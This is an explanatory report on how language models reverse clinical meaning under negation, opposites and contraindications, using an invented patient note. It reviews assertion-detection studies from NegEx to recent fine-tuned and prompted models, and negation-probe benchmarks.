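# Why language models reverse clinical meaning under negation and opposites

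## How clinical language carries direction, and what counts as reversing it

Large language models learn from text to predict how a passage continues. Clinicians and patients use them to summarize medical records, extract findings from notes and answer questions about treatment. A model can get the subject right and the direction wrong. It may report a symptom that the patient denied, or recommend the usual drug for someone whom that drug would harm. These mistakes are easy to make with clinical writing because the direction often depends on a small detail, such as the word "no", the prefix hypo- or hyper-, or a single laboratory value. A short invented note contains most of these forms.

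> A 71-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes has had three days of vomiting. She denies chest pain. Her chest X-ray shows possible pneumonia. Her father had colon cancer. Her potassium is 2.9 mEq/L and her eGFR is 24 mL/min/1.73 m². Metformin is contraindicated, so she should stop taking it.

Metformin is a common diabetes drug. The eGFR, or estimated glomerular filtration rate, measures how well the kidneys filter blood, and 24 is a poor result.

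The polarity of a clinical statement is its direction, which can be present or absent, high or low, recommended or ruled out. In this note, chest pain is absent, potassium is low and metformin is ruled out. A polarity error is an output whose direction is the opposite of what the text, image or evidence supports. Summarizing this note as "She has chest pain" would be a polarity error. "She has a headache" would also be a wrong summary, but not a polarity error, because the note doesn't mention headaches.

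### Cues, scope and assertion status

The word "denies" is a negation cue, and "chest pain" is its scope, the text it negates. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between free-standing cues such as "no" and "not", prefixes and suffixes such as "un-" and "-less", and words such as "deny", "refuse" and "lack", which are negative in meaning but contain no negative particle. A program that searched only for "no" and "not" would miss the one negated symptom in the example note.

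Scope is harder to identify than cues, even for human readers. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) describes a collection of radiology reports and biology papers in which linguists marked every cue and its scope. In one difficult sentence, asthmatics show "no primary impairment" of a hormone's metabolism. If "no" covers only "primary", the impairment exists but has some other cause; if it covers the whole phrase, there is no impairment. Context seldom settled such cases, so the team marked the wider scope by convention. A model that takes the narrower reading of such a sentence is therefore not clearly wrong.

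A negative word can also fail to negate. Vincze and colleagues cite a report in which enlarged lymph nodes "cannot be completely excluded", meaning they are possible. "Not always" means "sometimes". In "negative chest radiograph", the cue has no scope in the text, so the reader has to infer what the film was negative for.

The assertion status of a finding is how the note presents it. A widely used labeling scheme has six values: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, or belonging to someone else. Here the vomiting is present, the chest pain is absent, the pneumonia is possible, and the colon cancer belongs to the father. "Breathless when climbing stairs" would be conditional, and "return if fever develops" would be hypothetical. Assertion detection is the task of assigning one of these values to each finding in a text. "Possible" means that the writer of the note was unsure.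 The annotation rules in *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* use a separate low-confidence tag for the annotator's own doubt.

Clinical text usually has no word marking a finding as present. *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* treats findings with no explicit assertion as probably present, and most readers do the same. So if a summary drops "denies" from "denies chest pain", the symptom reads as a complaint. If it drops "father" from a note about a father's cancer, the cancer reads as the patient's own. Only the first is strictly a polarity error. The second assigns a true finding to the wrong person. Turning "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" overstates a finding without reversing it.

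### Opposites with something in between

Logicians distinguish two kinds of opposition, and clinical language uses both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) gives "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting" as contradictories, meaning one must be true and the other false. "He is happy" and "He is sad" are contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false, because a person may be neither.

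Having and not having chest pain are contradictories, but hypokalemia and hyperkalemia are contraries, because a patient can have neither. *Potassium Disorders* (2023), a review for family doctors, defines hypokalemia as a serum potassium below 3.5 mEq/L and hyperkalemia as a level above 5.0, so anything from 3.5 to 5.0 is neither. "Not hyperkalemia" therefore means a level of 5.0 or less, which can be normal or low. It is true of the woman in the note, whose potassium is 2.9, and would also be true if her level were 4.2. Hypokalemia implies "not hyperkalemia", but the reverse does not hold.

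The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) describes a widespread tendency in ordinary speech to strengthen "not X" into the opposite of X. Someone who says "I don't want to go" normally means that they want to stay away, although the literal words also fit indifference. Models learn from text full of this usage, so a jump from "not high" to "low" may follow human precedent, but it is still an error in a laboratory report.

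Swapping one contrary for the other is worse, because the treatments have opposite effects. The clinical reference StatPearls classes a potassium of 2.9 as moderate hypokalemia and recommends replacing potassium in most such cases. For hyperkalemia, *Potassium Disorders* lists insulin and diuretics among the acute treatments, but StatPearls lists insulin and loop diuretics among the causes of low potassium. A model that read hypo- as hyper- could therefore recommend drugs that lower this patient's potassium further. The reverse swap is also dangerous, because Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for concentrated potassium chloride injection lists hyperkalemia as a contraindication.

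### Why a contraindication is not a negated indication

"Recommended" and "ruled out" express two separate relations, though they look like another pair of opposites. An indication links a drug to a disease, while a contraindication is a feature of a patient that makes a treatment inadvisable even where it is normally indicated. The US labeling rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) give each its own section of a drug's label. The indications section must name the disease or condition the drug is meant for. The contraindications section must describe situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit, which can depend on the patient's age, sex, other treatment or state of disease.

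Both relations can hold at once. Metformin lowers blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, which the woman has, but her eGFR is 24. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2016), requires metformin's label to rule it out at an eGFR below 30, because in some patients with poor kidney function it can increase the risk of lactic acidosis, a potentially deadly build-up of acid in the blood. So "give her metformin" is wrong even though "metformin treats type 2 diabetes" is true. Similarly, potassium chloride is the obvious treatment for her low potassium, but Pfizer's label for the injection lists renal failure as a contraindication, so her eGFR calls for caution even though the drug would move her potassium in the right direction.

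The real negation of an indication is the statement that a drug does not work for a disease. The Code of Federal Regulations also provides for this in the indications section of the label. If people commonly believe in a use that the evidence does not support, the FDA may require the label to include a statement that evidence is lacking. A model that advised against metformin here by claiming that it does not treat diabetes would be giving safe advice based on a false premise.

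Some cases fall between "recommended" and "ruled out." The FDA recommends against starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45, but if the eGFR of a patient already taking it falls below 45, the agency asks the doctor to weigh the benefits against the risks. Below 30, the patient must stop taking it. At an eGFR of 38, the same woman would therefore get different advice depending on whether she was already taking metformin.

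### Four failures that look alike

An incorrect sentence about the note is often not enough on its own to show how the model failed. Four failures are easy to confuse, and each takes a separate observation to identify.

| Failure | Example from the note | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a statement | The summary lists chest pain as a current symptom | The finding appears in both note and output, with opposite polarity |
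| Ignoring a negation | The model answers that she has chest pain whether the note has "denies" or "reports" | The answer stays the same when the input changes to its negation |
| Dropping a finding | The summary never mentions chest pain | The finding is missing from the output, and a direct question about it gets the right answer |
| Not knowing the fact | The model continues metformin | The model also fails when asked, with no patient attached, at what eGFR metformin is ruled out |

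Reversal describes a model's output, and one possible cause is negation insensitivity, which means giving the same answer whether or not the input is negated. A single question cannot reveal this, so a negation probe pairs an item with its negated version. For example, a probe might ask whether the patient has chest pain, first with "denies" in the note and then with "reports". The correct answers are no and yes. A model that answers yes both times has ignored the cue. If it answers yes and then no, it has responded to the cue but applied it backwards, which is a different fault and probably has a different remedy.

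A model that always answers yes gets one item right in every pair. It scores zero if credit requires both items to be right, but if each item counts separately it scores 50%, which can be mistaken for partial understanding.

Omission is the easiest of the four to spot but the hardest to judge. Under the guidelines in *Developing a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus*, a risk factor is labeled "absent" only if someone considered it for the patient and found it negative. A summary that leaves out "no chest pain" loses that kind of information but states nothing false. Dropping part of an entry, however, can reverse its meaning, as when a medication list shortens "stop metformin" to "metformin".

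A model that has not learned the metformin threshold can give the same wrong answers as one that reverses meaning, since a random answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time. The main test is to ask for the threshold by itself. Rewording the question also helps, because a guess is more likely to change with the wording than a learned answer is. If the model states the threshold correctly and still continues the drug, it has learned the fact but failed to apply it.

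### How a model turns the note into an answer

A generative language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next and picks one. It then adds that token to the text and predicts again (Wollowski, 2024, *Large Language Models*). The model computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each candidate token. If candidate i has logit zᵢ, its probability is e^zᵢ divided by the sum of e^zⱼ over all candidates j.

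A language model can also classify text by predicting the next word. Lecture slides from Stanford University describe adding "The sentiment of the sentence is" after a sentence and comparing the model's probabilities for "positive" and "negative" as the next word. A clinical version would add "In this note, chest pain is" after a note and compare "absent" with "present". If "absent" has a logit of 2 and "present" has a logit of 1, "absent" gets about 73% of the probability, ignoring all other words. Raising the logit of "present" by 1.5 gives "present" about 62%. The procedure has no step that checks the answer against the note, so the word "denies" affects the answer only by changing the logits.

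Each token starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word or text. LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models* describes it as a vector in a high-dimensional space. Texts used in similar ways lie close together in this space, but similar use is only a rough guide to similar meaning. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token's list take in information from other tokens, in proportions that the model computes from the lists themselves. This is how "denies" can alter the information the model carries forward about "pain". If little of the information from "denies" reaches the final prediction, the model treats the pain as though nobody had denied it.

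A text encoder such as BERT reads a whole passage in both directions and produces an embedding or a label instead of new sentences. Most generative models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, read from left to right. When they read "chest pain: denied", the tokens for "chest pain" cannot use the word "denied", although later tokens can use both. An encoder that gets the direction wrong may give opposite texts embeddings that are too similar, or assign the wrong label, while a generative model writes the wrong sentence. A vision-language model takes in both images and text, such as a chest X-ray and a question about it, so it can misread the direction in either.

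Two ways of changing a model's behavior come up often in research on negation. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, which changes the numbers inside the model. Chain-of-thought prompting leaves those numbers unchanged and has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. The model predicts each new word from the text so far, including those steps, so once it has written "eGFR is 24, which is below 30", it can use that comparison when it makes the recommendation. If it misreads a cue in an early step, that error can also affect the recommendation.

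## Labeling findings in clinical notes as present, absent or uncertain

Assertion detection began as a search problem. Around 2000, a researcher who searched discharge summaries for "pneumonia" would get back many notes in which the clinician had ruled it out. Search programs usually ignored "no" and "not" because they were too common to index. Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, described NegEx, a program that identifies absent findings using a short list of negation phrases and a limit on how far each phrase can be from the finding. Researchers still use it as a baseline.

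### Cues within five words

NegEx processes one sentence at a time, after another program has marked the findings in it. It strips out the punctuation and looks for phrases from a list of 35. Some phrases on the list, such as "gram negative", only look like negations, and NegEx skips them. For real cues such as "no", "denies" and "without", it labels a finding absent if no more than five words separate it from the cue. A few cues, such as "unlikely", apply to findings that come before them.

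In the sentence "extremities showed no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema", cyanosis (bluish skin) directly follows "no", and three words separate "no" from edema (swelling). Both findings fall within the window, so NegEx correctly labels them absent.

Chapman and colleagues list "no cyanosis and positive edema" among the errors. Three words again separate "no" from "edema", so NegEx labels the edema absent although the patient has it, which is a polarity error. NegEx measures only distance, which is the same in both sentences, so it cannot detect that their grammar differs.

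A shorter window would fix the error in the second sentence but create one in the first. Five words is already too few for some of the long lists of denied symptoms that doctors dictate. Chapman and colleagues used 1,235 findings in 1,000 sentences to compare NegEx with an older program that negated everything from the cue to the end of the sentence. The older program caught more of the truly absent findings (88% recall, against 78% for NegEx). But when NegEx labeled a finding absent, it was more often right (84% precision, against 68% for the older program).

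Some errors come from ignoring what the verb means, rather than from the window. "We did not detect an infection" means the infection is absent, but "We did not treat the infection" means it is present. When NegEx negated a finding because of the word "not", it was right only 58% of the time, though there were just 24 such cases.

Rare negation cues cause NegEx to miss absent findings. Three phrases ("no", "without" and "no evidence of") accounted for 82% of the negations it identified correctly, and many less common phrases accounted for the rest. Half of the test sentences contained no cue from NegEx's list. Those sentences mentioned 631 findings, of which 19 were absent, and NegEx missed all 19.

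NegEx also had no label for uncertain findings. Its list of negation phrases included "versus", which was wrong all 16 times, because "pneumonia versus bronchitis" means the doctor hasn't decided. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the method to findings that are historical, hypothetical or about another person.

### Six labels and one overall score

The 2010 i2b2/VA challenge made the wider task a public contest. The organizers, a US medical informatics center (i2b2) and the Department of Veterans Affairs, supplied notes in which annotators had already marked each medical problem. Twenty-one systems competed to assign each problem one of the six assertion statuses. The data originally consisted of 349 training notes and 477 test notes from three institutions, according to *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition*. One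 institution's notes are no longer in the public release, which leaves 256 test notes with 12,592 problems.

The usual score is F1, which combines precision and recall. For one category, let TP be the number of findings correctly given that label, FP the number wrongly given it, and FN the number that should have had it but didn't. Then F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which runs from 0 to 1. The challenge ranked systems on a pooled F1, computed after adding up the counts from all six categories. Each problem has one true label and gets one predicted label, so every mistake counts once as an FP and once as an FN, and the pooled F1 equals the share of problems labeled correctly.

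That share depends mostly on the common categories. *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) lists 8,622 problems in the test set as present, 2,594 as absent, 652 as possible, 445 as hypothetical, 148 as conditional and 131 as about someone else. A program that called every possible and conditional finding present, but made no other mistake, would be wrong 800 times and right 11,792 times, giving it a pooled F1 of 0.94. Its F1 would be zero for both "possible" and "conditional", and it would enter every suspected pneumonia in the hospital's database as confirmed. A plain average of the six category F1 scores would expose the problem, at only 0.66.

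### Fine-tuned models, GPT-4o and rules on the same notes

Kocaman and colleagues ran the widest recent comparison on this test set. They all work for John Snow Labs, which offers the models they fine-tuned as part of its software library. The two main kinds of model they trained on the i2b2 training notes were BioBERT, a text encoder already trained on biomedical papers, and Llama 3.1, a generative model with 8 billion parameters. They compared these with GPT-4o, which received a prompt but no training on the notes, and with NegEx and commercial cloud services from Amazon (AWS) and Microsoft (Azure).

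| Method | Weighted average | Present | Absent | Possible | Hypothetical | Someone else | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in test set | 12,592 | 8,622 | 2,594 | 652 | 445 | 131 | 148 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.759 | 0.911 | 0.943 | merged |
| BioBERT, fine-tuned | 0.957 | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.787 | 0.918 | 0.913 | 0.590 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.901 | 0.937 | 0.891 | 0.692 | 0.677 | 0.805 | merged |
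| AWS | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.788 | 0.659 | 0.617 | 0.737 | – |
| Azure | 0.727 | – | 0.761 | 0.583 | 0.763 | 0.800 | 0.569 |
| NegEx | 0.897 | – | 0.897 | – | – | – | – |

The rows are not fully comparable. For Llama and GPT-4o, the team merged "hypothetical" and "conditional" into one label, so neither model was tested separately on the hardest category. The i2b2 terms forbid sending the notes to cloud services, so the team disguised personal details and medical terms before sending the text to GPT-4o, which may have made its task harder or easier. The team scored NegEx and the cloud services only on findings that at least partly matched the i2b2 ones. For NegEx, that left out 616 of the 2,594 absent findings, nearly a quarter, and its score of 0.897 would probably be lower with them included.

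Even so, some of the gaps are too large for the set-up to explain. Training on a few thousand labeled examples raised the score for "absent" from about 0.89 to about 0.97. A 2001 word list did about as well on that label as a prompted GPT-4o. No method in the table reached 0.80 on "possible". The weighted average, which counts each category in proportion to its size, hides these lower scores on "possible". The imaginary program that never recognizes an uncertain finding would get a weighted average of about 0.91, slightly higher than GPT-4o's.

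Models score poorly on "conditional" findings partly because of how the findings were labeled. *A context-blocks model for identifying clinical relationships in patient records* reproduces an i2b2 sentence about a man who denied chest pain, chest pressure, shortness of breath and "dyspnea on exertion". The annotators marked the first three absent but the dyspnea conditional, although he denied all four. Dyspnea on exertion is breathlessness that comes on with effort, so it is conditional by nature, but the scheme allows only one label per finding, and "conditional" doesn't record the denial. A model that answered "absent" would describe the patient correctly but be marked wrong. The test set has only 148 conditional findings, so a few dozen such cases would be enough to lower every model's score on them, although nobody seems to have counted them.

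### Prompting and low-rank fine-tuning in 2024

An earlier study, *Assertion Detection in Clinical Natural Language Processing using Large Language Models* (Ji, Yu and Wang, 2024), compared prompting with training more directly. It tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, both long out of date, using a plain question, chain-of-thought prompting, and two more elaborate versions of chain-of-thought. Self-consistency has the model reason several times and uses the most common answer. Tree-of-thought has the model explore several lines of reasoning and keep the most promising one.

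They also fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Kocaman and colleagues later used on Llama 3.1. LoRA keeps the model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For example, if W is a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B is 4,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,000. B and A together hold 128,000 numbers, compared with 16 million in W. This reduces the computing resources needed for training and limits how much a small dataset can change what the model learned earlier.

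On 588 findings from i2b2, excluding the "conditional" category, Llama 2 scored 0.86 on negated findings with a plain question, 0.88 with chain-of-thought prompting, 0.93 with self-consistency and 0.98 after LoRA fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 scored 0.53 with a plain question, 0.57 with chain-of-thought prompting and 0.69 with self-consistency. ConText scored 0.74. Both prompting methods helped somewhat on these notes, and fine-tuning helped Llama 2 more than either did.

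Ji and colleagues then tested the models on notes about snoring and sleep apnea from a medical center in Pittsburgh. The fine-tuned Llama 2's score fell from 0.98 to 0.14 on negated findings and from 0.96 to 0.36 on possible ones. No method scored above 0.50 on negated findings. Chain-of-thought prompting raised Llama 2 from 0.14 to 0.50 but lowered GPT-3.5 from 0.40 to 0.36. The sample had only 15 negated and 9 possible findings, so a couple of answers can change a score substantially. In four of the six categories, the fine-tuned model's score on the sleep notes also equals the plain-question score to two decimal places. Either the training changed almost nothing there or someone copied the numbers across by mistake. The drop is a reason to test a model on local notes before using it, but these results don't reliably show how large the drop is.

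NegEx would also have made one of the errors in that study. The note mentions joint stiffness, then discusses the treatment, and later describes the earlier symptoms as "no longer present", but the model labeled the stiffness as present. Giving a model more text does not easily fix such errors. Kocaman and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 did worse with the whole document than with two sentences on either side of the finding, but the shorter excerpt leaves out any cue beyond those sentences.

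### Radiology reports and German emergency notes

Radiology reports list many findings that the radiologist looked for and didn't see. In *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports*, Su, Babore and Kahn (2024) manually checked 2,800 terms in 984 reports from a US health system. They compared medspaCy, a rule-based toolkit that includes ConText, with CAN-BERT, an encoder trained on clinical notes, including the i2b2 data. Neither was trained on these reports.

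MedspaCy and CAN-BERT caught almost the same share of negated terms, with recall of 0.795 and 0.785, but medspaCy wrongly labeled far more terms as negated. Of the 884 terms it labeled negated, 569 were not, for a precision of 0.36. CAN-BERT was wrong on 94 of the 405 terms it labeled negated, for a precision of 0.77. (The article's text counts 387 truly negated terms and its tables count 396, but the difference is too small to matter here.) A program that labeled nothing negated would have been right on 86% of the terms, more than medspaCy's 77%.

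Su and colleagues made two choices that favored CAN-BERT. They set its cutoff at the best point on its results curve, which isn't possible with fixed rules. They also counted phrases such as "No clear pneumothorax" as not negated, and a rule triggered by "no" will usually get those wrong. A department that read such phrases as negated would find medspaCy more accurate. These phrases seem unlikely to account for most of the 569 false alarms, but the article gives no breakdown.

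The most recent comparison, *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used much newer models and 6,000 English-language radiology reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan. It covered 12 words that trigger alerts there, such as "fracture" and "infarct", and tested whether each model could tell when the report gave no cause for alarm. GPT-5.3 Chat, with ten worked examples in its prompt, reached an F1 of 0.974 on 1,200 test reports. Gemma 4 scored 0.957 and Qwen3.6-Plus 0.950. Small encoders trained on 4,200 human-labeled reports scored up to 0.985.

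The accuracy gap between prompting and training has therefore nearly closed on this task, at least for the best of the three large models. The two approaches now differ more in cost. Labeling the test reports cost about $21.80 with GPT-5.3 Chat and one cent with a trained encoder.

This task was easier than the i2b2 one, however. It had only two labels, and phrases such as "cannot be excluded" counted as positive findings, so the scores don't measure whether a model can tell "possible" from "present". The team also shuffled the reports from all three branches before splitting them into training and test sets, so the results don't show how a trained encoder would do at a hospital outside the training data, where Weng and colleagues expect differences in reporting style to lower its scores.

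They also tried distillation, in which a large model labels the training reports and a small one learns from those labels. This saves expert time, but the small model missed some of the rarer negations that radiologists write in shorthand, such as "(–) Metastasis". GPT-5.3 Chat recognized 97% of these. A BERT encoder trained on its labels recognized only 66%, while the same encoder trained on human labels recognized 97%. The distilled encoder still caught 99% of ordinary negated sentences, and its overall F1 of 0.949 obscures the fact that it missed about 57 of the 169 shorthand negations.

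Even a test set of 1,200 reports is too small for the rarest forms. It contained only nine alert words in what the team called speculation unrelated to abnormal findings, as when a report notes no infarct but suggests another scan to make sure. Recall on those nine ranged from 0.52 to 1.00 across models, which means very little when a single word changes recall by 11 percentage points. None of the tested keywords contained negation inside the word, as in "nontumoral".

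The language of the notes is a further obstacle. In *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, Diaz Ochoa, Layer and colleagues (2025) tested three models on German emergency department notes. A German biomedical BERT, fine-tuned on the hospital's own notes, had an F1 of 0.84 for recognizing negations. GLiNER, a general-purpose extraction model, scored 0.35 without such training, and Mistral Nemo, a generative model with 12 billion parameters, scored 0.25. Mistral found only 16% of the negations. The hospital's system drops symptoms marked as negated, so with Mistral most negated symptoms would have stayed in the patient's profile as real ones.

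These results can't be attributed to German alone, because privacy rules kept the models on the hospital's own servers, which ruled out larger ones, and nobody ran the same models on comparable English notes. The team had 150 annotated notes and set aside 15% of them, or about 22, for validation. The difference between 0.84 and 0.25 would probably remain in a larger sample, but the exact scores might change.

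The task in all these studies is to label a finding mentioned in the text, which is narrower than answering a clinical question that depends on that finding. The studies also do not pair each note with a version that has the opposite meaning, as a negation probe would.

### Correct labels that go wrong later

Hospitals usually want to know whether a patient has a disease, rather than get a label for a single sentence, and small errors can add up when many labels are combined. Schmidt, Ibing and colleagues (2026), in *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing*, searched the records of people with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, for complications such as narrowed bowel and abscesses. Their rule-based system's precision fell from 0.84 when judged by note to 0.48 when judged by patient, and GPT-4's F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.66.

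The system gave each patient the most severe label found in any of their notes, so one false complication was enough to mislabel a patient with a healthy bowel. The study had 49,572 notes from 584 patients, or about 85 each. If each note without a complication had a 2% chance of being falsely labeled with one, and the errors were independent, a healthy-bowel patient with 85 notes would have an 82% chance of at least one false label. A system with 98% accuracy on notes can therefore have poor accuracy on patients. This arithmetic can't explain the entire drop, because real errors are not independent and the patient-level answers came from a separate review of the whole chart.

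A label can also lose its direction when a program translates it into a standard vocabulary. *NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) describes a system that suggests diagnoses from a patient's history. A language model first sorts the symptoms into those present and those denied. A second step matches each symptom, by exact wording or embedding similarity, to a term in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of signs and symptoms. The system then scores diseases, counting a present symptom as +1, a denied one as −1 and an unrecorded one as 0.

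In 26 cases, the matching step turned a denied symptom into an affirmative term, which then counted as evidence for a disease. Denied hemoptysis (coughing up blood) became "Hemoptysis", and "No remarkable family history" became hereditary fructose intolerance. Denied pain became "Pain insensitivity", a rare and serious disorder in which a person can't feel pain. That match is understandable, because embeddings capture similar use and both phrases are about pain and its absence. But someone who denies pain is usually well. The evaluation covered 750 case reports, but Singh gives no total for denied symptoms, so the 26 can't be turned into an error rate.

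The same system also made the opposite mistake of inventing denials. For a 64-year-old woman with sarcoidosis, a disease that forms clumps of inflamed tissue, the language model listed seven symptoms as absent, but the case report contained no explicit denial of six of them, including cough and fever. NSIDDx scores a disease by comparing the patient's symptoms with those expected for the disease. It adds 1 for each match, subtracts 1 for each contradiction, and divides the total by the number of expected symptoms. Sarcoidosis scored −0.024 and ranked last, although the language model had ranked it first. When a researcher deleted the six invented denials, the score rose to 0.073. These scores are consistent with a total that rose from −1 to +3 on a list of 41 expected symptoms. The researcher then added an enlarged spleen, which a scan in the report had implied, and sarcoidosis moved to first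 place.

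## Negation probes and the effect of model size

Unlike the labeling studies, negation probes test a model on opposite versions of the same note or question. For example, a researcher might ask a model "Which of these drugs lowers blood sugar, metformin or amoxicillin?" and then, separately, "Which of these drugs does not lower blood sugar?" The answer should switch from metformin to amoxicillin.

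### Why the two answers need scoring together

A model that gets half of the negated questions right may be answering at random, or it may be able to answer every original question but apply the negation half the time. Its accuracy on the original questions distinguishes these two cases.

A good score on negated questions can mislead as well. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) tested models on negated questions, changing "Who invented the telescope?" to "Who didn't invent the telescope?", for example. A model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, repeated its original answer less than 3% of the time. Models trained on four other datasets repeated theirs 48% to 94% of the time. The paper raises the possibility that the SQuAD model was biased and did not understand negation any better. A model that declined every question containing "not"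 would almost never repeat an original answer.

Scoring pairs would not expose a model's habit of changing its answer whenever a question contains a negation. Exposing it requires a control item with a negation that doesn't affect the answer, such as "Which of these drugs, neither of which is new, lowers blood sugar?" In *NegNLI-BR*, Westhelle and Moreira (2026) built a Portuguese benchmark around the distinction between negations that change the answer and those that don't.

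Negated yes-or-no questions are also hard to score, because English speakers often use "not" to invite agreement. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked the same negated questions in two ways. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 78.5% right on questions worded "Is it incorrect that...?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" It got 17.5% right with "Is it not correct that...?" or "Is it not valid to conclude that...?", and its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. If someone asks "Is it not correct that she is allergic to penicillin?" and she is, most people would say yes, which the answer key counts as an error. Many of Sonnet's wrong answers may therefore reflect ordinary usage, and a clinical probe should avoid this wording.

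### BERT, GPT-3 and the missing check on knowledge

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted negations into fill-in-the-blank statements and compared five early models' answers. The largest BERT completed both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog". It gave "fly" a slightly higher probability after "Birds cannot" than after "Birds can". On 305 statements adapted from SQuAD, the five models gave the same top word with and without the negation 42% to 62% of the time.

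BERT could learn to handle negation when trained directly to do so. Kassner and Schütze first trained BERT from scratch on artificial text with equal numbers of negative and positive sentences, but it completed only about 20% of unseen sentences correctly. When they fine-tuned BERT to classify such sentences as true or false, it classified every unseen one correctly.

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, tested whether larger generative models still mishandled negation. One test used statements such as "Ibuprofen isn't a type of", and measured the share of the weight on a model's top predictions that went to words like "medicine", which would make the statement false. Scores range from zero (best) to one (worst). GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 0.083, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 0.172. Within the family that includes GPT-J, the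 smallest model did best.

The test did not check whether each model had learned the original fact, so its results don't establish that larger models are worse at negation. A small model that doesn't associate ibuprofen with medicine can avoid the wrong answer, and so score well, even if "isn't" has no effect on its output.

Truong and colleagues also gave the models pairs of sentences and asked whether one followed from the other. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, beat GPT-3 on four of the five negation tests, in one case by 0.767 to 0.525. They concluded that instruction training matters far more than size. This comparison supports their conclusion, although OpenAI did not disclose its training data, which might have included similar exercises. Their other evidence is weaker, because they report that the much smaller FLAN-T5, also trained on instructions, beat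 GPT-3 on most of these tests, but their table shows it ahead on only two of the five.

Researchers at the time doubted that making models larger would help. In Quanta Magazine's 2023 article *Chatbots Don't Know What Stuff Isn't*, the computational linguist Allyson Ettinger described negation failures as "fairly consistent as models got larger". But Truong and colleagues had already seen ChatGPT do well on some of their harder examples, and they warned that their findings might not hold for newer models.

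### Identical answers to opposite questions

Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, added the missing check by counting a failure only when a model answered the original question correctly and then gave the same answer to the negated one. They also gave the model a passage containing the answer. In one example, the passage describes Jimi Hendrix setting fire to his guitar at a 1967 festival. Mistral 7B answered "Jimi Hendrix" both when asked who did this and when asked who did not.

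The team used four formats: yes or no, a choice of four answers, filling in a blank, and a free answer. Their score divides the number of failures by the number of all questions. This slightly penalizes models that answer more of the original questions correctly, because they have more chances to fail. On yes-or-no questions, Mistral scored 31.7%, slightly worse than ChatGPT's 30.9%, but Mistral had answered 91% of the original questions correctly and ChatGPT only 76%. As a share of the original questions each model got right, the failure rate is 35% for Mistral and 41% for ChatGPT. The table gives this adjusted rate for every format.

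| Share of known answers repeated under negation | Yes or no | Choice of four | Fill in the blank | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 41% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 71% | 57% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 70% | 51% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 55% | 35% | 60% | 31% |

All four models are now far out of date, but their results are still informative. Format mattered as much as the choice of model. Mistral repeated its original answer more than twice as often with four options as with a free answer. Three of the four options correctly answer "Who did not...?", so random guessing would score 75%. Every model scored lower than that on the negated questions, and Llama scored 31%, which means the models chose the original answer more often than chance.

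The models were more likely to repeat the original answer to a negated question when that answer was a well-known person or thing. Llama did so 31 points more often for the most popular quarter of answers than for the least popular quarter. Better knowledge of famous names can't explain a gap that large, because Llama answered at least 85% of the original questions correctly in every format. Kim and colleagues suggest that a strong association overrides the wording of the question. If the same is true in medicine, the risk would be greatest for the best-known pairings, such as metformin and diabetes.

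Small differences in these results mean little. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 356 questions per format, so the 1.7-point gap between Claude and Mistral on free answers amounts to six questions. The team cites this gap as evidence that accuracy and coherence do not always go together.

### Negating the wrong part of a sentence

A model can respond to a negation and still misjudge what it applies to. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2026) tested this with 1,261 sentences. For each one, the model had to pick the true negation from four options. A clinical item of this kind might start from "The patient who takes warfarin has a headache."

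| Option | Sentence |
|---|---|
| True negation | The patient who takes warfarin does not have a headache. |
| Local negation | The patient who does not take warfarin has a headache. |
| Contradiction | The patient who takes warfarin feels perfectly well. |
| Paraphrase | The patient on warfarin is suffering from head pain. |

The local negation contains the word "not" but doesn't negate the main claim about a headache. A model that only detects negative words can't distinguish it from the true negation.

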